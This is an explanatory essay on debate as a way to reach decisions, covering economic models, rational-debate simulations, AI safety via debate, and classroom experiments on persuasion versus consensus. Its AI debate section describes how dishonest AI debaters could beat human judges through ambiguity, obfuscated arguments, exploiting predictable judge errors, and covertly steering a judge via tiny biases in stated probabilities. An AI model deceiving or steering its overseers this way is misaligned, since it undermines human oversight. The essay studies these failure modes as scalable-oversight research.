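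Advocates may stop looking too early. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods. If the advocate for expansion finds something in the first period, the advocate for cuts can no longer win, only force a draw, and will give up unless the city also pays for draws. But then the city sometimes pays advocates who did nothing. The city wastes less if the advocates take turns, because it can see what the first one found before deciding whether to pay the second for a win or a draw. However, taking turns makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

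Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can hide what they find. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study a single adviser who can hide findings, and who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion. The further apart their opinions are, the harder the adviser works to gather information, and the less of it the adviser reveals. Mill's sincere opponent might therefore do excellent research but withhold the findings that weaken their case, so someone else would need access to the same sources.

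### Time for only two arguments

Debaters often know more than they have time to say, and *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) asks how a listener should decide when they do. In the model, a question has five aspects, each of which favours one of two sides. The listener wants to pick the side that most aspects favour but, unlike the debaters, doesn't know which aspects favour whom. The debaters cannot lie, and each can only point to aspects that favour their own side. Since every aspect can go either way, there are 32 possible cases, all of which count equally. There is time for only two arguments. With time for three, the listener could always decide correctly by asking one debater to name three favourable aspects.

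A listener who tossed a coin without hearing anyone would get 16 of the 32 cases wrong, on average. Hearing one argument from each side and counting them only reduces the average to 15. In 30 of the cases, both sides have at least one aspect in their favour, so the count is 1–1 and the listener still has to toss a coin.

Letting one debater make both arguments is better. If citing any two favourable aspects is enough to win, the debater wrongly wins in the ten cases where exactly two are favourable. Glazer and Rubinstein reduce these errors to four by putting aspects 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and requiring both arguments to come from the same group. A debater with three favourable aspects must have two in the same group, while a debater with only two has both in the same group in just four of the ten cases.

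If the debaters speak simultaneously, even the best rule produces five mistakes. If one speaks and the other replies, the best rule produces three. It counts only certain replies:

| First debater argues from aspect | Replies that defeat the argument |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose aspects 1, 2 and 3 favour the first debater, who argues from aspect 1. The opponent can truthfully cite aspect 4 or 5, but only aspect 2 would count as a reply, and it doesn't favour the opponent. When the opponent fails to cite aspect 2, the listener learns that it favours the first debater too. Restricting the replies in this way lets two arguments carry information about aspects that nobody mentioned.

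The rule fails in three cases. The first debater wrongly wins when only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, favor that side, and wrongly loses when aspects 1, 3 and 5 do. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule for two arguments of this kind fails in fewer cases.

Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other, so whoever speaks first wins when those are the two arguments. Every rule that keeps mistakes to three has some pair like this. An audience may therefore be judging sensibly even if its verdict on the same two facts depends on the order in which it hears them.

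Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already treat some replies as stronger than others, and gave questionnaires to students in Tel Aviv. One asked how to answer evidence that education had deteriorated in Bangkok, given equally good evidence that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When the evidence of decline was from Amsterdam instead, 78 percent of another 62 students chose Brussels. A city's location has no bearing on whether education improved in most capitals, but a debater who passes over the nearest city seems to admit that it doesn't support their side. The samples are small, and the students were choosing arguments rather than judging a debate.

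Everyday rules of this kind don't get the number of mistakes down to three, however. If listeners require a speaker to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city from elsewhere with another from elsewhere, they get seven cases wrong. They would get only four wrong if they heard a single speaker who had to name two cities from the same region. So with rules that ordinary people could follow, one advocate can inform a listener better than two.

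Different powers for the debaters change the results again:

| Procedure | Cases wrong out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Coin toss, nobody speaks | 16 |
| One argument each, listener counts them | 15 |
| One speaker, any two arguments | 10 |
| Reply must come from the same region | 7 |
| Simultaneous arguments, best rule | 5 |
| One speaker, two arguments from one group | 4 |
| Argument and reply, best rule | 3 |
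| Argument and reply, concessions allowed | 0 |
| Speaker lists three aspects, opponent refutes one | 0 |

The zero for concessions is the most interesting result for critics of debate. Suppose aspects 2, 3 and 5 favour the first debater, who opens by conceding aspect 1. Under Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, the opponent must then show that aspect 2, 3 or 5 favours them, and can't, so the first debater wins by conceding a point. Whoever designs the scoring therefore chooses whether conceding means losing, and in this model that rule is harmful.

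In the last procedure, the first debater claims, without proof, that three aspects favor their side, and the opponent wins by disproving one. This rule would counter the Gish gallop, because each extra claim would add a risk of losing. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a related result by Lipman and Seppi, who found that a listener can believe one party until someone refutes them, even if the parties can prove very little. Some computational models of AI debate also rely on an opponent finding a single false step. All of these approaches require an opponent who knows where the error is and can prove it in the time allowed.

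The model partly supports the charge about speed, because a shortage of time does cause mistakes. But how the listener treats replies can matter more than the number of arguments. With two arguments, the listener can make 15 mistakes or three, depending on how replies are treated. The model also supports the complaint about scripts, because under the best rule a true and well-prepared reply loses if it doesn't answer the argument just made.

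Debates about reform may also be biased towards the status quo. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler models debates with several issues and finds that arguments against an option do more to settle the outcome than arguments for one. Some objections that apply equally to a sweeping reform and to the status quo still favour the status quo.

### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

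Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, leave out the judge and ask whether the debaters end up with true beliefs. They adapt a framework from the philosopher Gregor Betz's *Debate Dynamics* (2013), which defines a position as a complete set of answers to the questions under debate.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a bridge is unsafe, whether repairing it would cost more than replacing it, and whether the town should replace it. Three yes-or-no questions give eight possible positions, one of which is true. The argument "the bridge is unsafe and repairs would cost more, so the town should replace it" eliminates the position that accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. Anyone who held that position moves to a remaining one, changing as few answers as possible. Valid arguments never eliminate the true position, so with enough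 of them only the true position remains.

Betz's debaters could argue from their own beliefs or their opponent's, but always for a conclusion they already accepted. Handfield and colleagues also let debaters argue against themselves or refuse to debate. Each debater gains a fixed number of points for every true belief held at the end and loses one point for every change of mind. If a true belief is worth 2.5 points, a debater will change their mind at most twice to gain one true belief.

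Debaters find the truth fastest by arguing from premises they believe to conclusions they reject, which is unpleasant because it forces them to revise their own position. When debaters care little about truth, they usually refuse to debate, and on average half their beliefs are true, just as at the start. When they care somewhat more, and the debate has a four-in-five chance of continuing after each turn, they can face a prisoner's dilemma: both would be better off making arguments that might unsettle either of them, but each does better by arguing only from what they believe to other things they believe. When they care even more, often one debater searches while the other takes fewer risks and benefits from the results. Both search as hard as they can only when truth matters a great deal to them and the debate is fairly short.

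When both debaters care more about the truth, they can end up less accurate. This happens in a narrow range of concern for truth, between the level at which they refuse to debate and the level at which they debate well. In that range, neither has a single best way to argue, so both vary their arguments unpredictably, as people do in rock, paper, scissors. This is stable only if each keeps the other indifferent between the available options, and the more one debater wants the truth, the more often the other must make arguments that don't lead to it. The result assumes two perfectly calculating players, so it is a weak guide to how people behave.

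The effect of mistakes seems more likely to carry over to real debates. If debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, they can rule out the truth by accident, and more argument may take them further from it. In long debates, pairs who reach a stalemate can then do better than pairs who keep going until only one position is left.

Handfield and colleagues assume that people are obstinate rather than deriving it, so their model doesn't show that debate makes people obstinate, though Boyd might cite it for that view. The people in the model aren't trying to win and have no audience to impress, so by the definitions used for the other formats they are closer to deliberating than debating. They still hold back arguments that would help both of them. Removing the prize for winning would therefore not be enough to make people search for the truth together if they also dislike changing their minds.

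## The theory of AI debate: whether the honest side can win

Companies train AI systems partly by asking people to rate answers and rewarding the system for the ones they prefer. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. People can judge many things they can't do, such as whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, but few could tell whether a thousand-page proof is correct. Scalable oversight has to cover tasks like writing such a proof, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate as a way to do this.

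In their version, the debaters are two copies of the same system, and a human judge picks the one that said the most useful true thing. Irving and his co-authors hope that training on these verdicts will teach the system to give answers it can defend, so that people can later ask it questions without staging a debate. This depends on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave to be tested by experiment.

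Unlike in tournament debate, nobody assigns sides in the full proposal, and both systems may give the same answer. A debater can win by exposing one flaw, even if the rest of the opponent's case is sound, whereas tournament debaters lose credit for points they leave unanswered.

A debater who changes their answer still loses. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If Alice had switched her answer to Hawaii, she would have lost, even if Hawaii is the best choice. The rule makes sense for fully trained systems, which should have thought of Hawaii at the start, but it would be a poor one for two people still working out where to go.

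### Narrowing a claim to one step

A judge can check a claim that is too large to examine directly if the debaters keep dividing it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add, and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to count them all. Bob disputes the total, so Alice must say how many primes are in each half. She says 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob knows that the upper half has only 10, so he challenges that count, and Alice has to divide that half too.

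| Range that Bob challenges | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up saying that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 times 11. She can choose where to put the extra prime, but she can't get rid of it, because the counts for the parts have to add up to her total. If she had said 25, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won. It takes seven halvings to narrow a hundred numbers down to one, and only 40 to narrow down a trillion.

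Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, as a completed sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution. A judge who can only check one advocate's proof can settle these. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, including who wins from a given position in a game of Go with a limit on moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any PSPACE problem by watching a debate, provided both debaters play optimally. Similarly, a novice who can't tell which of two Go moves is better can still count the score after two champions have played the game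 out.

The comparison slightly understates what a single advocate can do, because the judge in this version can't ask questions. In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a judge who asks one advocate randomly chosen questions can also settle any PSPACE problem. But his method requires writing the problem as algebra, which nobody can do when the answer depends on what a person would think of a paragraph. The theoretical case for a second debater is therefore strongest for questions that require human judgement.

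The theorem assumes that the judge never gets the last small step wrong and that Bob always knows which half is false. Bob must therefore be able to count the primes in a range of any size. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### When the truth takes longer to explain

Summer is hot because the tilt of the Earth's axis makes sunlight strike more directly and days last longer. Many people believe a simpler, false explanation, that the Earth is closer to the sun in summer. One online critic of AI debate argues that such cases put the honest side at a disadvantage, because every extra step in an explanation is another place to attack it. If an explanation has 20 steps, and each survives attack 95 percent of the time, all 20 survive only about 36 percent of the time. A false explanation with four weaker steps, each surviving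 90 percent of the time, survives about 66 percent of the time.

An honest debater has a way around this, because refuting a falsehood can take less time than explaining the truth. For example, someone who claims that distance from the sun causes the seasons has to explain why January is hot in Australia. Also, under Irving and colleagues' rules, the debate follows one line of argument, so the opponent can't attack all 20 steps. If the opponent picks one without knowing how the judge will react, the attack works 5 percent of the time. But if the opponent can predict the judge's mistakes, it works whenever there is a mistake to exploit, which is 64 percent of the time. The objection is therefore more serious when the judge is more predictable, and training on thousands of debates rewards a system for learning what its judges get wrong.

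The same critic compares debate to an efficient market. If people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get, the market will supply too many lollipops. Likewise, skilled debaters supply whatever persuades judges, so more skill helps only if the truth is what persuades the judge.

Irving and colleagues have a similar worry about judges who already believe something false. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or avoiding the kinds of questions that people judge badly. They think debate works above some level of judging ability, and that whether people reach that level is an empirical question.

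### Dishonest debaters in practice

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI with people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood physics argued about a puzzle before a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. A typical puzzle asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) The researchers aimed for judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

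At first the debaters could write what they liked, and the debates didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, and the honest side had no way to make them answer. When an honest debater asked what would happen if the ice had frozen unevenly, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Dishonest debaters also broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made claims that were each true. Voice and delivery played no part in this, because the debates were in writing.

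Barnes and colleagues therefore changed the rules so that both debaters stated their case at the same time, in a few claims totalling no more than 250 characters, and raised objections to each other's claims. The debate then moved to one disputed objection, and this process repeated until the judge had to decide only a very narrow question.

This made ambiguity the dishonest side's best tactic. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub spills over. The debater could defend the claim about displacement by saying that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, and the claim about spilling by saying that it meant the ice and the air together. Explaining this trick took more text than the rules allowed, and the explanation was hard for the judge to follow.

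The next remedy was a form of cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, taken when the opponent made a statement and didn't yet know which part would be attacked. The copy has to say whether the iceberg includes the air. If its answers are consistent, one of the two claims is false, and if they aren't, the judge sees the contradiction. Software debaters are easy to copy this way. For people, the researchers proposed teams of two, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers the question.

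Judges also had to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. They could then accept whatever both sides agreed on and rule against anyone caught in a lie, without comparing the two cases as a whole. Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty remains the best strategy even though two AI systems might both lie, but they admit the assumption could cause problems in training.

They thought cross-examination helped, but they gave no accuracy figures, and most of the debates took place within the project. So the debates are good evidence that these tricks exist, but weak evidence of how often they would work.

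### Errors that nobody can find

Cross-examination doesn't help when the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is. Elizabeth Barnes played both sides in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that the honest side's answer was right, because the alternative would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But as the dishonest debater she could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, and as the honest debater she couldn't say what was wrong with the argument.

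An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Barnes with pointing out the problem in 2020.

For example, quick tests can show that a large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose two debaters know that a 600-digit number is the product of two different primes, but neither can find those primes. The dishonest one says the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, and claims that no range contains it. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest debater has to challenge one at random, so they expose the lie one time in a thousand.

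The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because a true argument may also have 1,000 steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the true argument will be correct, but so will nearly every step in the false one. Barnes's group found that it could build false arguments like this for all the physics puzzles it was studying.

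In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener could believe a speaker until the opponent refuted a claim, because the opponent knew which claim was false. If the opponent doesn't know, the judge can trust only arguments small enough for the debaters to search for errors. This shrinks the class of problems debate can solve most of the way from PSPACE to NP, where a single advocate would be enough.

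### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, respond by reducing the computation the honest side must do. In the 2018 theory, the honest side might have to simulate an astronomically long computation. Under the new rules, it needs only a feasible number of steps, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power.

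Suppose an AI system follows written instructions to read 10,000 emails and decide whether a company broke a contract. A second system can repeat the work and name the first step that goes wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This avoids obfuscated arguments, because the honest side can check every step. But it only works for questions that someone can answer by following such a procedure in a reasonable time, and many expert judgements don't come from a written procedure.

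People also give different answers to the same question on different days, so the protocol assigns each human judgement a probability of "yes". Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) set out the rules in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. At each step, the first debater states this probability. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the two numbers together determine the outcome, so neither debater can choose it. If the second debater disputes the stated probability, the judge answers that question many times and compares the average with the first debater's figure.

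The number of times the judge must answer the same question doesn't depend on the length of the task, but with the protocol's constants it is more than 19 million, even when errors in single steps have little effect on the result. Theorists often pick such constants to keep a proof simple, and a practical version might need far fewer answers. The answers also have to be independent of one another. A person would remember having answered before, so the judge would have to be a large crowd or a model trained to imitate one.

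Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and others, covers more questions. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and argues that the estimate is too high or too low. The estimator no longer has to find the error. In the example of the 600-digit number, it can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9 percent chance of being true, which is consistent with one of them being false. The prover can't improve on these estimates unless it can locate the factor.

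An estimator could also assign 99.9 percent to each of an honest prover's 1,000 true claims, and it is very hard for the prover to demonstrate the difference between 99.9 percent and certainty. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the estimates are slightly wrong. Li and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. The guarantee holds on average over many questions but may fail on a particular one, and the estimator's winning strategy can depend in complicated ways on what the prover does.

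Li and colleagues remove both weaknesses for the same class of questions. In their example, Alice defends an assumption in her social science paper by saying that most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. She claims that 66 do. If fewer than 50 do, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so Bob catches a false one about a quarter of the time by picking at random. Ten runs of the debate would expose her about 94 percent of the time. If she claims only 50 papers, a single false claim could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check them all. The protocol lets him win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to error.

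Debate avoids a lot of checking when papers rest on other papers. With three layers of 99 claims each, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each layer, about 300 runs would catch a lie 99 percent of the time.

Honesty is then the best strategy for both sides, whatever the other does, but only on questions that have a sturdy argument. If exactly 50 papers support Alice, she is right but still loses unless she can find a different argument. A chain of 20 steps that all have to hold is five times as sensitive as her claim about 66 papers. Li and colleagues reasonably think people should be suspicious of fragile arguments built on fuzzy human judgements, but a truth that needs a long explanation, as in the critic's example, remains a hard case. They also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better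 if its only information about human judgement is the answers to individual questions.

The theorems make different demands on the honest side, and all of them idealise the judge:

| Protocol | What the judge must do | What the honest side needs |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Check one small step without error | Unlimited computing power |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Answer each small question with a fixed probability, independently each time | A procedure it can carry out in full |
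| Prover-estimator debate | Give a fixed answer to each small question | A stable argument |
| Li and colleagues | Give a fixed answer to each small question | An argument that tolerates some errors |

### Judges with predictable mistakes

These theorems guarantee the conclusion that follows from the judge's answers to small questions, but a judge can give the same wrong answer every time. If the judge has a false belief about one of these questions, a debater who steers the argument to it can win with a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris, Witte and Akata made this argument in 2026, called the exploitation of such errors judge hacking, and suggested that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

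Suppose a dishonest debater could steer the debate to any of 100 small claims, and a judge is reliably wrong about 10 percent of them. With a single judge, the debater almost certainly has a mistake to exploit. If three jurors vote and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about only 2.8 percent of claims, but the chance that it is wrong about at least one of the 100 is still 94 percent. With seven jurors, that chance falls to about 24 percent. If all seven share the same false beliefs, as seven copies of one AI model might, the extra jurors don't help.

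A jury that looks accurate on average may therefore still be unsafe. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and his co-authors consider it crucial that juries be accurate on even the worst claim a debater can reach. In a test on randomly chosen claims, the seven independent jurors would be more than 99 percent accurate, but a skilled liar would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding a claim they get wrong.

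### Steering a judge who reaches the right verdict

Holland, Zhu and Xue point out that a debater may want something besides winning. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater can prove this with accurate evidence while choosing examples that suggest the damage came from neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which wasn't the question being debated and which the other side had no reason to contest.

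Holland and colleagues analyse this in the 2023 protocol, where the debater states a probability at every step. The rules have to tolerate small inaccuracies because even honest debaters work from estimates. A debater can therefore convey information by pushing each number slightly up or down. One toss gives almost no evidence of whether a coin lands heads 51 or 49 percent of the time, but after 10,000 tosses the two coins typically differ by 200 heads, which is easy to notice. Similarly, over a long debate, a debater can reveal a great deal about a second question without making any step inaccurate enough to challenge, and its chance of winning hardly changes.

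One proposal is to let the opponent also challenge the average error over many recent steps. Making the window four times as long halves the smallest steady push that the judge can detect, but it requires more checking. This method works against a debater who always pushes in the same direction, but it is not claimed to keep other information out of the debate.

Their theorem measures how much the debate reveals about the second question, and what the debate reveals may be true, since the bridge may really have been neglected. The proof therefore shows that a debater can influence the judge on matters outside the debate. The further claim that this influence can deceive the judge depends on the bridge example and on what is known about how people respond to selected evidence.

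## Experiments on people who argue to win

Debaters' own beliefs hardly matter in most models of debate, because someone else decides. But they do matter when pupils who argue in class later sit exams on the subject, or when politicians who argue in parliament vote. Experimenters have used two main methods to study how trying to win affects such debaters. Some ask one group to persuade a partner and another to reach agreement, then compare what the groups learn. Others randomly assign people a side and measure how far their beliefs shift towards it.

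### Persuading a partner or reaching agreement

*Deliberation versus Dispute* (Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert, 2009) describes an experiment with about 100 twelve-year-olds near Tarragona, Spain. Over eight science lessons, the pupils considered three dilemmas about energy, such as which kind of power station the city should build. For each dilemma, they read background material and wrote down their position. Then 65 of them spent 15 minutes in discussion with a classmate who disagreed. Of these, 31 tried to persuade their partner and 34 tried to agree on a solution. Another 35 pupils worked alone, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option.

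All the pupils took the same test before and after. It had short questions about energy sources and an essay recommending an energy plan, which the researchers scored against eight criteria. Both parts are out of ten:

| Group | Facts, before | Facts, after | Essay, before | Essay, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Consensus | 1.7 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Alone | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

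The consensus group did best on both the facts and the essays. On the facts, the only statistically significant difference was between the consensus group and the pupils who worked alone. On the essays, the consensus group beat both of the others, and the persuaders did not reliably beat the pupils who worked alone. This is decent evidence that trying to win made the essays worse, but only weak evidence that it made pupils learn fewer facts.

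In their essays, only 39 percent of the persuaders admitted a weakness in their own plan, compared with 65 percent of the consensus group. The persuaders were also less likely to explain their plan's advantages. Both results came despite an essay task that should have suited the persuaders, since it told pupils to be convincing. The two groups were about equally good at finding fault with the options they rejected. Only eight pupils across all the groups credited a rejected option with an advantage.

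Recordings of the conversations suggest why. Persuaders made about twice as many bare assertions as consensus pairs, such as "I'm right and that's all". Two boys who disagreed about nuclear power and fossil fuels each ended by saying he would not change his opinion. A consensus pair with the same disagreement ended up favouring wind farms on treeless land, to spare the local wildlife. Manin's debate between two policies would have excluded that third option.

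But Felton and colleagues had told the persuaders, including the boys who refused to budge, to maintain their position until the end, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wanting to win from that of being forbidden to concede. Debaters usually face both conditions, which makes the result more relevant to debate than to arguments between friends. The pupils had no judge, however, and they argued for their own views instead of assigned sides. The scores measured what pupils knew and how well they supported a plan, but nobody checked whether wind farms were the right choice for Tarragona.

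Experiments with older students mostly favour consensus too. *The effects of discourse goals on written arguments in elementary school students* (Shi, 2024) reviews several of them. In one, by Asterhan and Babichenko, undergraduates discussed a scientific concept online with a partner who was secretly following a script. The scripts contained the same ideas and differed only in whether the partner sounded combative or collaborative. Students with the collaborative partner learned more. This is a cleaner test than the one in Tarragona, because neither group could learn more just by hearing more ideas. Another experiment, by Villarroel and colleagues, came close to measuring accuracy directly. Trainee teachers looked at graphs while they argued, and those seeking consensus were more likely to read a graph correctly when it contradicted their view.

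### What talking to anyone does

Some of the consensus group's advantage over pupils who worked alone may have come simply from working with others. *How Effective Is Peer Interaction in Facilitating Learning?* (Tenenbaum, Winstone and colleagues, 2020) combined 71 studies of children and teenagers, few of which concerned winning an argument. Pupils who worked with others learned more than those who worked alone, by 0.45 standard deviations according to Clearing House Unterricht's summary for teachers, *Alone, in pairs, or in groups* (2023). An advantage of that size would put the average pupil who worked with others ahead of about two thirds of those who worked alone.

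The instructions made a large difference. According to The Hechinger Report's *The science of talking in class*, telling children to reach a consensus, or to make sure they understood their partner's perspective, helped them learn. Just telling them to discuss something often didn't, because children tend to repeat what they already believe. Debate might therefore work better than aimless discussion but worse than well-organised deliberation, and students could learn less if their school replaced debates with unstructured group work.

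Practice in arguing also seems to improve people's skill at arguing more reliably than their knowledge. Clearing House Unterricht (2023) summarises a meta-analysis of studies on computer programs that get students to argue with one another. The programs improved students' argument skills by 0.39 standard deviations but had no effect on their knowledge of the subject.

### When persuasion did better

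Shi's own experiment, with eight classes of ten-year-olds at a Chinese primary school, had the opposite result. In three classes, children tried to persuade a classmate who disagreed with them, passing a sheet of paper back and forth. In two classes, children used the same method to seek agreement. The other three classes had ordinary teacher-led discussions. The four topics included whether a mother should give a late delivery driver a bad rating and whether a poor village should build a timber mill. After discussing each topic, the children wrote a letter giving their opinion.

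For the last three topics, the teachers handed out facts supporting both sides. Persuaders based about 30 percent of the points in their letters on these facts. The figure was about 12 percent in the consensus classes and lower in the ordinary classes. The persuaders kept most of this advantage when they later wrote about a new topic they hadn't discussed. They were also better at refuting objections. On the third topic, 37 percent of them refuted at least one opposing point, compared with 13 percent of the consensus children. The persuaders also more often attacked the point itself instead of just offering a different one.

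The result for refutation depends partly on how Shi scored the letters. Shi ranked refuting an opposing point above "dismissal", which means mentioning the point but leaving it unanswered. One girl in a consensus class supported a child who wanted to use her phone freely, but wrote that the child's parents were right to worry about her eyesight. Shi counted this as dismissal, although it was also a sensible concession. The reply that phones may cause short-sightedness but an easy operation can correct it counted as a direct refutation. This scoring favours children who argue like debaters. The two groups brought up opposing points about equally often, and children in both rarely weighed the two sides or combined them.

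The finding about evidence is harder to dismiss. Someone trying to win has a reason to search a list of facts for useful ones, whereas two children who want to agree can do so without reading it. Shi suggests that young children have had much more practice at arguing to get their way than at deliberating, so they may have agreed too quickly. If so, the experiment compares competent persuasion with poor deliberation. It also compares only three classes with two, so one unusually good teacher could account for part of the difference.

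### Arguing both sides, then agreeing

In the 1970s, the psychologist David Johnson and his brother Roger developed constructive controversy, a teaching method meant to combine the energy of people trying to persuade with the fairness of people seeking agreement. *Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) illustrates it with the question of whether civil disobedience is good or bad for a democracy. The teacher divides the class into groups of four, then splits each group into two pairs and assigns them opposite sides.

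1. Each pair researches its side and prepares the best case it can.
2. The pairs present their cases while the other pair listens and takes notes.
3. Each pair attacks the other's evidence and reasoning and defends its own.
4. The pairs swap sides, and each argues sincerely for the position it has just attacked.
5. All four drop their sides and write a joint report that combines the best arguments from both.

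Every student then takes a test on both positions. The third step looks just like a debate, but nobody wins, and students know throughout that they must agree on something at the end. This gives them a reason to remember the other pair's good arguments, because they will soon need them.

Johnson and colleagues combined the results of studies comparing constructive controversy with other methods. On achievement, which includes the quality of decisions, it beat debate by 0.40 standard deviations. If that is right, the average student taught this way would outscore about 66 percent of students who debated. But the figure is an average of only six comparisons, whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Treating them as independent and equally weighted gives a 95 percent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 0.85. Their most striking figure, an advantage over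 debate of 1.35 standard deviations in the quality of students' reasoning, comes from a single comparison.

They also report an advantage of 0.68 over what they call concurrence-seeking, in which students avoid disagreement and compromise quickly. This is a good argument against excessive politeness, much like Manin's, but it is weak evidence about deliberation among people who are willing to disagree, like the consensus pairs in Tarragona.

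The evidence comparing debate with private study is less clear. The meta-analysis compares the two directly only on how much students liked one another, how supported they felt and how highly they thought of themselves. Debate did better on all three, by between 0.45 and 0.85 standard deviations, but each figure comes from only two comparisons, and none measures learning. On achievement, constructive controversy beat private study by 0.87 and debate by 0.40, so debate might be about 0.47 ahead of private study. This indirect estimate is weak because it assumes that the two sets of studies used similar students, topics and tests.

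One experiment did compare all three methods. Johnson and others gave 72 eleven- and twelve-year-olds material on both sides of an issue, and had them use constructive controversy, debate it or study it alone. Debaters rehearsed the material more than the children who studied alone, looked for more information, and reconsidered and changed their views more. The children who used constructive controversy did all of these things the most. The summary of the results doesn't include a test score. The finding about changed views seems to count against Boyd's claim that debate makes people obstinate, at least compared with studying alone. But the children had assigned sides, so some of them may have persuaded themselves of the side they were given.

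The designers of the method ran many of these studies and did the meta-analysis. In the blog post *Constructive Controversy*, Johnson (2015) recalls that the benefits of disagreement seemed clear to him as a young professor, and that he set out to develop a theory and run studies "to confirm the theory". The results may still be right, but researchers who believe in a method may teach it with more enthusiasm than its rival, or choose tests that suit it. For example, a test on both positions suits students who have argued both. A fairer comparison would have the debaters argue each side once, and would leave the teaching to people with no stake in the outcome.

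Other researchers have since used the method, although they seldom compare it with debate. *Constructive Controversy in Engineering Undergraduate, Masters, Doctorate, and Professional Settings* (Smith, Matusovich and Zou, 2017) describes a study by D'Eon, Proctor and Reeder in which students changed their opinions more often after constructive controversy than after open discussion. They still held their new opinions a few days later, while students from the open discussions tended to return to their old ones. The paper also reports on eight teams of students in Hong Kong who used the method to merge their solutions to engineering problems. Teams that confronted each other before combining their ideas produced the best solutions, and teams that went straight to consensus got on best. Vollmer, Gockel and Manser (2025) found that 116 students who used the method felt they had learned from it,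 but people are poor judges of how much they have learned.

### Coming to believe an assigned side

In constructive controversy, students must later argue against the side they started on. Tournament debaters keep the same side for the whole debate, and Schwardmann and colleagues measured how this affects their beliefs. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 topics, at two in-person and two online tournaments.

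One debate was about whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Beforehand, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If true, this would help the side arguing for regret. To encourage honest answers, the researchers made each debater's chance of winning a cash prize depend on the estimate. An estimate of *r* percent gave a chance of 1 − (1 − *r*/100)² if the statement was true and 1 − (*r*/100)² if it was false.

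Under this rule, exaggerating lowers a debater's chance of winning. A debater who thinks the statement is 60 percent likely to be true, and reports 60, would win 76 percent of the time on average. Reporting 80 to support the team would lower that to 72 percent. A debater who still gives an answer that favors the team has therefore probably come to believe it.

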